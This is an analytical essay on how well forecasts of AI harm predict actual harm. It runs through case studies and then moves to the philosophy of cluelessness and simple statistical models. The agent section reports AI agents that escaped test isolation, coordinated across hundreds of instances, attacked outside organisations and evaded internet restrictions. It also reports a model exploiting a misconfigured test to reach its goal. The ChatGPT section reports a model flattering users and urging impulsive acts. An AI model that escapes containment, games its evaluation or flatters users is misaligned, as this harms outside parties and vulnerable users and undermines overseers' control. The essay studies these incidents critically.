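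The most useful count comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. It reviews every case that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024, identifies what each creator used AI for, and estimates what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes the main results, which are that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive content was cheap to reproduce without AI.

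The cost matters because a forecast of AI harm is a claim about what AI adds. If a campaign could have hired a voice actor to make the same false recording, voters would probably have heard it anyway. The harm due to AI is then only what AI changed, such as by making the fake quicker to produce or more convincing.

Other evidence from 2024 supports the review. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during European elections, mostly among people who already held the views expressed. In the United States, the security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes. PolitiFact also reports that Daniel Schiff, a researcher who tracks political deepfakes,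 thought they had stirred up hostility between the parties and helped entrench misleading views of candidates.

None of this evidence measures how many votes changed. WIRED's collection would have missed fakes that spread only in private messages. The Knight reviewers had publicly predicted before the election that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. The American sources are also not fully independent, since Schneier endorsed the Knight review and PolitiFact relied partly on Schneier. Even so, the evidence is good enough to conclude that the strongest warnings overstated the harm in 2024.

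The warnings could have helped prevent the harm they predicted, as in Merton's self-defeating predictions. Online platforms had made commitments on election safety, and the consultant's fine may have deterred imitators. But people who wanted to deceive voters kept doing so by ordinary means, which suggests that not needing AI did more to limit their use of deepfakes than fear of punishment did.

Overstating AI's harms can itself do harm. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, two researchers argue that people overestimated AI's influence on election results. The Knight Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerated claims can draw attention from other harms, lead to poor policy and reduce trust in democracy. The concern about attention is plausible, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 did not explicitly ban "nudification" apps.

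The reassuring result from 2024 may no longer hold. The American Prospect (2026) describes American politics as inundated with deepfakes, and reports that most state laws on them only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who had worked on the GPT-2 credibility studies, told the magazine that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems". However, more deepfakes does not necessarily mean more influence, and the accounts of the people who make them are unreliable. The operators of the Russian campaign in Latin America said they had tried to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia, but OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

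The four-way classification of harms introduced earlier has no category for this case, a foreseen harm that mostly didn't occur. Coverage doesn't reflect false alarms either. If three harms on a list account for everything that goes wrong, coverage is 100%, and it stays at 100% if the assessor adds 90 harms that never happen. Judging assessments only by coverage therefore rewards long lists, even though each false alarm can take money and attention from a real danger.

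### Emotional reliance and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card* that August, before most users received the new voice mode. The card's section on emotional reliance describes some early testers who spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, including one who said, "This is our last day together."

OpenAI wrote that such remarks appeared benign but needed further study. It suggested that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but also affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. But the card gave no rate for emotional reliance and set no limit above which OpenAI would delay a release.

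In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different versions and topics at random but let them choose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round.

A month later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

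OpenAI has explained how the update passed its tests. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this new signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

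The user trial was worse than having no information because people often like being flattered, so the sycophancy that made a model harmful could also raise its score. Well before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had reported sycophancy in five AI assistants and evidence that people's ratings partly encouraged it. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, had included an instruction against sycophancy since February 2025.

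OpenAI also wrote that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A flattering reply can do more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants comments on a poem, so harm could have grown even if the model had stayed the same.

In October 2025, OpenAI first published rates of emotional attachment and mental distress among ChatGPT users, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. It is unknown how much these groups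 overlap.

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in distress for other reasons, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot. The figure for emotional attachment is closest to the harm described in the system card, but it does not show how many of those people had withdrawn from friends or family.

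In the same post, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, 14 months after the system card had named the risk. OpenAI's later forecast for GPT-5.4 was still inaccurate, despite having a test.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI responded in November, denying responsibility for his death and arguing that he had misused the product. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI that month, four of them over suicides. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

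These are allegations, and neither the complaints nor OpenAI's denials establish what caused any of the deaths. On the published record, OpenAI had foreseen emotional reliance but had not measured it when it released GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs proved that staff had tested for sycophancy and reported a serious problem, the case would be reclassified as a harm that the company foresaw, measured and allowed to occur.

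### Agents that attacked outside organisations during tests

The incidents of 2026 happened before the systems involved reached the public, and in some cases the safety tests created the opportunity for harm.

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

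METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to harm Hugging Face, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models, one internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The incidents dated back to April. Code from one model ran on 15 outside systems.

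Developers had good reason to expect something of this kind. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking test in which a setup mistake had left the intended target offline. The model instead obtained the answer through the computer that hosted the test. It stayed within OpenAI's systems and did no damage, but the incident showed that a capable model could exploit a badly configured test to reach its goal.

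OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for severe risks, also covered harm that could occur before release. The 2025 version called for safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. For models one level below, the main requirement was to have safeguards in place before release. OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold for safeguards during development was therefore too high to prevent this incident.

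Tests of dangerous abilities are risky partly because testers often remove the safeguards that would protect the public, so that they can see what the underlying model can do. The barrier around the test then has to provide nearly all the protection, and in these cases it failed. Assessing the model alone would not have revealed a mistake in that barrier.

The number of agents probably mattered too. A developer that tested agents one at a time would have learned little about what hundreds of them would do after finding a way to communicate. Other researchers had warned about interactions between AI systems, but usually meant products from different companies. Here every agent came from one developer, which could have tested them together much more easily than separate companies could.

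The problem continued after it became widely known. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. The company had almost certainly foreseen the risk before this incident, but foreseeing it was not enough to contain the agent.

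Under the classification, agents reaching beyond their tests is a harm that OpenAI had foreseen and observed on a small scale, but that still occurred. OpenAI may not have foreseen the coordination among hundreds of agents. A study that counted harm only from release day would leave out all of these breaches, however carefully it compared the system cards with later incidents.

### What four cases can show

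| Case | Main forecast | Tests beforehand | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early text generators | Disinformation, impersonation, spam and phishing | Credibility, propaganda and detection; forum monitoring | Wider misuse than expected by 2022; large fraud losses and one influential political campaign by 2026 | Fraud foreseen but not measured; propaganda measured by stand-ins |
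| Election deepfakes | Severe damage to societies | A survey of experts | Few viral fakes and no demonstrated effect on results in 2024 | No suitable entry: foreseen, but little harm found |
| ChatGPT | Emotional reliance | No release test for reliance or sycophancy | A withdrawn update; signs of attachment in 0.15% of weekly users; disputed lawsuits | Foreseen but not measured |
| AI agents | Models exploiting flaws in tests | Tests of hacking ability | Attacks on outside organisations before release | Foreseen and observed, but still realised; coordination possibly unforeseen |

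Somebody had named the main kind of harm beforehand in all three cases other than election deepfakes, where the harm seems to have been small. Three cases would be weak evidence about AI harm in general even if they were a random sample. If p is the true share of cases in which somebody names the main kind of harm beforehand, the chance of finding three out of three is p³. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.37, so the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 37% to 100%.

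The sample was not random, either. A search that begins with well-known forecasts misses harms that nobody forecast, and famous failures are much better documented than ordinary ones. Even so, the election deepfakes show that forecasters sometimes overstate harm, and the ChatGPT update shows that a company can name a risk and still release a product without testing for it. To estimate how often either happens, researchers would have to choose systems at random on the day of release, before anyone knew which would cause harm.

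## The argument that foreseeable consequences are a poor guide to total consequences

Sampling systems at random on release day would show how often forecasts miss harms that somebody later records. It would not show whether releasing each system was the better choice, because that depends on everything the release leads to, including good effects and effects that nobody ever traces back to it. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether anyone can judge acts by their total consequences. They use the term "cluelessness" for our inability to tell which of our actions has the better total consequences. The problem is most awkward for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. But Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

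### Whether remote effects fade

In 1973 the philosopher J.J.C. Smart proposed that remote effects soon shrink to almost nothing, like "the furthermost ripples on a pond". G.E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903, though more hesitantly. If they were right, an assessor who looks a few years ahead would see nearly everything that matters.

Greaves replies with the example of helping an old woman across the road. The help slightly changes when both people reach every later place, and they delay others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does follows partly from the help at the crossing. The number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation, rather than shrinking as ripples do.

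James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) gives a darker example, quoted in Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit in southern Germany kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her looked like the better act, but Hitler would never have existed if the bandit had killed her. Lenman called the foreseeable effects of such an act "a drop in the ocean" of its total effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, a teaching handout, explains that the argument also applies to Hitler's own acts. Starting the Holocaust changed who came to exist afterwards, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since Hitler obviously did act wrongly, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

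Shiller defends a modern version of the ripples. If many events are truly random, an act only changes the odds of various futures. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing any particular card after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie made Hitler possible, but may have left the odds of some equally murderous dictator about the same.

Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. A player starts with the first coin and switches coins whenever one lands against its bias. The chance of heads on the hundredth toss is slightly less than 51%, so the choice of starting coin has almost no effect on the result by then.

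This is a good reason to doubt that small acts make a good or bad century more likely. But the argument depends on random events being common, and Shiller limits the conclusion to routine acts, which seems to exclude launching a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. Also, even if two acts give the same odds of a good century, the history that follows one could be much better than the history that would have followed the other.

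### Elgin's model

Unlike Smart, Shelly Kagan argued in 1998 that we can reasonably assume that unforeseen good and bad consequences roughly balance, and can therefore largely ignore them. Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), tested this assumption with a simple model. Someone must choose between two acts, A and B. A's foreseeable consequences are 10 units of value better than B's. Each act also has n unforeseen effects, each as likely to be good as bad. Elgin used this model to examine how often B turns out better overall.

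Suppose each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The variances of independent effects add, so the total of one act's n unforeseen effects has variance n, and the difference between the two acts' totals has variance 2n. The standard deviation of that difference, a rough measure of its typical size, is √(2n).

For large n, the difference closely follows a bell curve centred on zero. B turns out better if its unforeseen effects beat those of A by more than A's foreseeable advantage, d. The probability of this is

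P(B better) ≈ Φ(−d / √(2n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 10, the results are as follows.

| Unforeseen effects per act (n) | √(2n) | −d / √(2n) | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | −0.71 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | −0.22 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | −0.07 | 47% |

Elgin gives a chance "greater than 40%" for 1,000 effects. The general formula in Elgin's appendix works for effects of any size, but this figure fits effects that each add or subtract one unit. An exact count for such effects gives 40.3%, slightly below the approximation, because the two acts tie in 1.7% of cases. If a good effect added one unit and a bad effect changed nothing, the chance would be only about 33%.

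Kagan is partly right, because most of the unforeseen effects cancel. With 1,000 effects each, the two acts have 2,000 units of effects between them, and a typical net difference of 45 units is about 2% of that. But 45 units is still more than four times A's foreseeable advantage. Greaves makes the same point using the theory of random walks. Someone who steps left or right at random tends to end up further from the start the more steps they take, and the average distance is proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

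Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is "barely more reliably good than acting completely at random". This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, and A's lead of 10 units is arbitrary. If each act had 1,000 effects and A's lead were 100 units, B would turn out better only about 1.3% of the time. Cowen (2006) similarly argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when long-run estimates are very uncertain.

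Burch-Brown replies in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that larger acts may also have larger hidden consequences. Whether this defeats Cowen's argument depends on whether the hidden consequences grow in number or in size. Suppose A's lead rises from 10 to 100 units. B's chance falls from 41% to 24% if each act also has ten times as many hidden consequences, but stays at 41% if each act still has 1,000 of them and every one is ten times as large.

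### Why A is still the better bet

None of this is a reason to choose B. *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (Norcross, 1990) gives an example in which a dictator asks a visitor to decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. The fate of a second prisoner, Jones, depends on that decision and on a coin toss whose result the visitor never learns. On heads, Jones shares Smith's fate, and on tails, Jones gets the opposite. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 lives on average, while choosing death saves 0.5, so the visitor should obviously choose life.

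Norcross then adds a third prisoner, Wilson, with a separate coin. Choosing life for Smith now saves two lives on average, compared with one for choosing death. But it turns out worse a quarter of the time, when both coins land tails and saving Smith kills the other two.

Finally, Norcross supposes that the decision also settles the fates of seven million other prisoners. If a separate coin toss decides each prisoner's fate, choosing life for Smith leads to more survivors only about 50.015% of the time. But it still raises the average number of survivors by one, from 3,500,000 to 3,500,001. The visitor can be almost completely unsure which choice will save more people and still have a good reason to save Smith.

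The average that Norcross uses is expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In Elgin's model, the unforeseen effects of both acts have an expected value of zero, so A's expected value is 10 units higher than B's, however large n is. Elgin is right that decision reliability falls towards 50% as n grows, but Norcross is right that A is still the better choice.

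Lenman was not satisfied with this kind of reply, because he thought the reason to save one life would be extremely weak against such enormous unseen stakes. Chappell, in a post also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, answers that the strength of the reason depends on "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", since Smith's life is worth just as much to Smith when millions of other lives are at stake.

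Chappell also points out that maximising expected value was never meant to maximise the chance of the best outcome. A driver who slows down at a blind corner nearly always finds the road clear, and would have done slightly better by keeping up speed. Slowing down is still sensible because the road is occasionally blocked.

### Whether the odds are equal

The coins in Norcross's prisoner example have known odds, but we have no such odds for which dictators the future will have. Lenman objected that the expected-value reply assumes a principle of indifference, under which we treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no more reason to expect one than another. In its general form, this principle contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of a book about which we know only that its cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red"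 and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten named colours.

Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but argues that some narrower version must be true, because statisticians who analyse medical trials make similar assumptions. She thinks the narrower version clearly applies to the old woman. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible story has the dictator appear because nobody helped her. The two possibilities cancel, so the unforeseen effects don't change which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

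In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that requiring exactly equal odds is too strict. For example, helping the woman makes the helper more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. Friederich would call the cluelessness simple as long as we have no reason to think one act's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's.

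The word "substantially" matters because a slight tendency can add up over many effects. Suppose each of A's 1,000 unforeseen effects has a 49% chance of being good instead of 50%. Each is then worth −0.02 units on average, and together they are worth −20. This outweighs A's lead of 10 units, so B becomes the better bet by 10. With 10,000 effects, a chance of 49.9% would be enough. The expected-value reply can therefore work for any number of unforeseen effects, but the more there are, the more closely the good and bad ones must balance on average.

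### Patterns of action

Burch-Brown replies that even if we can't know the total consequences of a single act, we may have good reason to think that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and can recommend strategies based on those patterns.

In Elgin's model, repetition can make foreseeable effects a much better guide to total consequences. Suppose somebody faces 100 independent choices between two acts. In each choice, one act has a foreseeable lead of 10 units, and each act has 1,000 unforeseen effects. Always choosing the act that looks better gives a total foreseeable lead of 1,000 units. The standard deviation of the total difference in unforeseen effects is √(2 × 1,000 × 100), or about 447 units. The chance that always choosing the other act would have turned out better is about 1.3%, compared with 41% for a single choice.

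This reasoning relies on the law of large numbers, which says that averages stabilize as cases accumulate. Burch-Brown notes that the law applies only to events that we can reasonably treat as having an underlying probability distribution. According to one proposal, we can do so when the small influences on an outcome are numerous and mostly independent, or when the links between them cancel out. Burch-Brown adds that it is hard to say exactly when this happens. If all 100 choices share a hidden flaw, the harm from each adds to the total instead of averaging out.

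### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks that what she calls complex cluelessness is a harder problem than simple cluelessness. In these cases, we have specific reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be substantially better than those of another, different reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

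Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on good data about the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population, since the survivors may have children and parents may change how many children they have. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and the effect could be larger than the direct benefit. Greaves also cites a worry that outside funding for health services could reduce the pressure on governments to provide them. These possibilities don't cancel out as the stories about the old woman do, because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical.

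Greaves suggests that people in this position may need to use a range of probability estimates, because the evidence doesn't single out one. Suppose the foreseeable consequences of one act are 10 units better than those of the alternative, and reasonable estimates of the expected difference in their unforeseen consequences range from −30 to +30. The total expected difference then ranges from −20 to +40, so the foreseeable 10 units don't settle the choice. One rule Greaves considers permits either act, a stricter one permits neither, and a third leaves it indeterminate which acts are permissible. She thinks this indeterminacy best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing a job or a university course has the same structure, and that most people cope with such choices well enough.

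*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Friederich tries to explain the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness by how acts cause their effects. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it would survive them. Helping the old woman leads to a particular child's birth only because countless other details happen to be right, whereas smoking causes lung cancer in people with all sorts of lives. Friederich argues that simple cluelessness typically involves sensitive links, and complex cluelessness insensitive ones. An exception is a traveller who is heading for the harbour and reaches an unmarked fork. Her cluelessness is simple because she has no reason to prefer either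 road, but the causal link is insensitive because the wrong road would make her miss the boat under almost any circumstances.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. In the bednet case, this could mean leaving out the effects on population and counting the lives saved. This approach matches common sense, but it makes the choice depend on which consequences somebody declares unknowable. A company that wants to release a product has an interest in declaring the inconvenient ones unknowable.

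In *A Bit Less Clueless* (2026), Slater offers consequentialists two other replies. One is to accept that we seldom know whether an act is right but deny that this makes the theory false. Chappell similarly argues that we should decide what matters before asking whether we can find out how to achieve it.

Slater's other reply uses "closed scenarios", cases where an act cannot have massive causal ramifications. For example, if two strangers are alone on a spaceship that will explode in an hour and one shares some painkillers with the other, the act can't affect who exists in later generations. Consequentialists can therefore judge some acts easily. But Slater doesn't expect many people to find either reply satisfying, and closed scenarios offer little help to anyone whose choices affect the wider world.

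### Deciding whether to release an AI system

Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a new model now and waiting six months. It assesses both options and finds that releasing now has better foreseeable consequences. How much should this reassure anyone that releasing now has better consequences overall?

If the choice resembles Elgin's model with 1,000 effects, the assessment raises the chance that releasing now is best from 50% to about 59%, which is weak evidence of a good outcome. But nobody knows how many unforeseen effects a release has or how large they are, so the 59% is only an illustration. A regulator who cares about the next five years can ignore most of the effects that worried Lenman, and the assessment is a better guide when there are fewer unforeseen effects. With only 30 per option, the option that looked worse would turn out better only about 10% of the time. These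 figures also change if the total includes only harms, which can't cancel each other, or if effects are correlated or a few are enormous.

Assessment is worthwhile even when its result is a weak guide to the outcome. In Elgin's model, choosing the option that looks better gains 10 units on average over choosing the other, however many unforeseen effects there are. If the developer could learn which way half of the 1,000 effects of each option would go, the average gain would rise to about 26 units, and the option that then looked better would turn out to be better about 76% of the time.

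The argument also does not show that unforeseen effects are mostly harmful. Elgin assumes that they are as likely to be good as bad. Delaying a release has unforeseen effects too. A critic who expects the unforeseen effects of a release to be harmful overall needs evidence, as does a developer who expects them to be beneficial. The calculation with 49% showed that even a slight tendency either way could determine whether the overall effect is good or bad.

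Some such evidence exists for AI, but it may point both ways, so many release decisions look more like the bednets example than the old woman example. A model that finds flaws in software could help defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Releasing it could also push rival companies to launch their own models sooner and test them less. These two arguments are not symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. A developer who counts these effects as zero because they are uncertain is assuming that they balance.

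Friederich's distinction suggests that assessors should look for effects that would occur under a wide range of circumstances. For example, a chatbot that is always available and agreeable could draw some users away from their friends. Researchers can study this effect even if nobody put it on the original list. A chatbot will also change who meets whom, and so which people exist in a hundred years, but those effects are too sensitive to small changes in circumstances for any test to trace. They also give no reason to favour either releasing the chatbot or withholding it.

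The model also affects how to judge developers afterwards. If a sound choice between two options turns out worse 41% of the time, a single outcome, good or bad, is poor evidence of how carefully the developer made the decision. Investigators would learn more from what the developer knew and tested at the time, such as what OpenAI's staff had found before the company released GPT-4o.

A developer also has an advantage over the bandit who spared Angie, because some effects of a release become visible while the developer can still act on them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Chappell argues that large unseen stakes should make us want more information and look for it where we can. Much of that information about an AI system becomes available only after people start using it, so a release is safer if the developer can reverse it.

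## When foreseen harm predicts total harm

In Elgin's model, an unforeseen effect is as likely to be good as bad, and each effect is independent of the others. Neither assumption suits an assessment that counts only harm. Harms can't cancel each other, a single fault can cause thousands of them, and a few may be far larger than the rest. Foreseen harm can therefore be an excellent guide to total harm or a nearly useless one, depending on how foreseen and unforeseen harm vary.

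### Coverage depends on averages, correlation on spread

Take a set of comparable systems, such as the chatbots that companies released in one year. The total harm from each is T = F + U, where F is foreseen harm and U is unforeseen harm, both in the same unit. Three numbers describe how F and U vary from one system to the next:

- σF is the standard deviation of F, roughly how far a typical system's foreseen harm lies from the average.
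- σU is the same measure for U.
- ρ is the correlation between F and U. It is 1 if they rise together along a straight line, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

The correlation between F and T is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is σF² + ρσFσU, because T contains F itself as well as U. The standard deviation of T is √(σF² + σU² + 2ρσFσU). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

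corr(F, T) = (σF + ρσU) / √(σF² + σU² + 2ρσFσU)

This formula doesn't include the averages of F and U, but coverage across the whole set depends only on those averages. Coverage can therefore be low when the correlation is high, and vice versa, as two invented examples show.

In the first case, unforeseen harm (U) is always four times foreseen harm (F), so coverage is 20%. Since σU is 4σF and ρ is 1, the correlation between foreseen and total harm is (1 + 4) / √(1 + 16 + 8) = 5/5 = 1. Anyone who ranked the systems by foreseen harm would also rank them correctly by total harm, but they would underestimate every total by a factor of five unless they knew the ratio from earlier systems.

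In the second case, foreseen harm (F) averages 90 units with a standard deviation of 10. One system in ten also causes 100 units of unforeseen harm (U), while the others cause none, and which systems do so is unrelated to F. U then averages 10 units, a tenth of total harm, but its standard deviation is 30, three times that of F. Coverage is 90%, yet the correlation between F and total harm is only 10 / √(100 + 900), or about 0.32. Squaring this gives 0.1, so differences in foreseen harm account for a tenth of the variation in total harm. An assessor who knew F exactly would be right about nine systems in ten but couldn't identify the tenth, which causes about twice as much harm as each of the others.

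The formula also assumes that the assessor knows F, but in practice the assessor has only a forecast of it. If the forecast is related to U only through F, its correlation with total harm is its correlation with F multiplied by F's correlation with total harm. A forecast that correlates with F at 0.8 would then correlate with total harm at 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.25. OpenAI's comparisons of predicted and actual failure rates are evidence about how well forecasts correlate with F, but not about how well F correlates with total harm.

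### What links the two kinds of harm

The correlation between F and T depends strongly on ρ, the correlation between F and U. With the spreads from the second example, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 would raise the correlation between F and T from 0.32 to 0.69. If ρ were −0.5, the correlation between F and T would be −0.19, and systems with less foreseen harm would tend to be slightly more harmful overall. The value of ρ for real AI systems is unknown because no study has measured their total realised harm, but some of the factors that affect ρ are fairly clear.

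Exposure is probably the strongest link between foreseen and total harm, since a chatbot with ten million users will usually cause more of every kind of harm than one with ten thousand. But the assessor has to count only the exposure that involves the AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates everything that a business activity puts at risk from the part that an AI system's output influenced. If a bank makes a million loans and uses AI to help decide a thousand, only those thousand should be used to estimate how much harm the AI could do through its lending advice.

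Harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. A forecast of 2025 incidents based on the 2023 rate would have been about five times too high. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and Trout works for a company that insures AI agents.

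Exposure is also much less useful for deciding which version of a chatbot to release than for ranking products, because two versions of one chatbot will usually have similar numbers of users. F and U may correlate closely across all chatbots because some are much more popular than others, but the developer can't use that correlation to choose between versions.

Carelessness also links foreseen harm to total harm, and it can differ between systems that are used equally. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' models. Results varied dramatically between models of similar age and ability, apparently because their safeguards differed. An organisation that skips one basic safeguard may well skip others, so a high rate of one listed harm could be a sign of unlisted ones. The experiment didn't test this, but incident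 investigators could, by checking whether the same deployers are repeatedly involved in unrelated kinds of harm.

A weakness in the system can also cause both foreseen and unforeseen harms, so that the two rise or fall together. Suppose a model often misreads dates. A hospital's assessment might list wrong medication schedules, while nobody foresees missed court deadlines. Both harms would fall if the developer fixed the model's handling of dates.

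Other changes move F and U in opposite directions. A safeguard against phishing reduces F, but if fraudsters switch to a scam that nobody listed, it also raises U. Some improvements involve a similar trade-off without any attacker, as memory did in the invented chatbot example. Harms can also appear at different speeds. If fraud shows up within weeks and the loss of professional skills takes years, a comparison after one year will include most of F but little of U.

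### Many small harms make a predictable total

Suppose a system causes 10,000 unforeseen harms, each with an average size of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, their variances add up to 10,000, so the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100, or 1% of the expected total of 10,000.

The noise is the same as for 10,000 effects in Elgin's model, where the total is centred on zero. Total harm is easier to predict because harms all have the same sign, so their total has a large average and the noise is small relative to it.

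If earlier systems of the same type had each caused about 10,000 units of harm that their assessments didn't list, an assessor could reasonably add 10,000 units to the next forecast without knowing what the specific harms would be. Builders similarly add a percentage to a budget for problems they can't identify in advance. The method only works if the new system resembles the old ones, which is a strong assumption for AI models that gain new abilities every few months.

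Even when total harm is predictable, foreseen harm may not reliably show which of two options is less harmful. If each option has 10,000 such harms, the difference between their unforeseen totals has a standard deviation of about 141 units. An option with 500 units less foreseen harm would turn out worse only about once in 5,000 choices. If it had only 10 units less, the choice would again be close to a coin toss, though the two totals would typically differ by little more than 1%. These figures assume that the harms are the same size on average under each option. If they averaged 1.1 units instead of 1 under the option that looked better, its unforeseen harm would be 1,000 units higher, and it would cause more total harm despite having 500 units less foreseen harm.

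### When harms share a cause

*R-BED* notes that expected losses can be added together even if the losses depend on each other, provided each has a finite average and no loss is counted twice. Dependence does affect how much the total varies around its average, and so how large losses can be in a bad year.

If every pair of the 10,000 harms has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their total is

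√(n × (1 + (n − 1)r))

where n is the number of harms and each still has a standard deviation of 1. With r = 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, this comes to about 1,005 units instead of 100. The average is still 10,000, but the uncertainty has risen from 1% to 10%. Adding more harms no longer helps, because the uncertainty approaches √r, or 10%, however many there are. With r = 0.1, it is about 32%.

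AI systems tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The number of suppliers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

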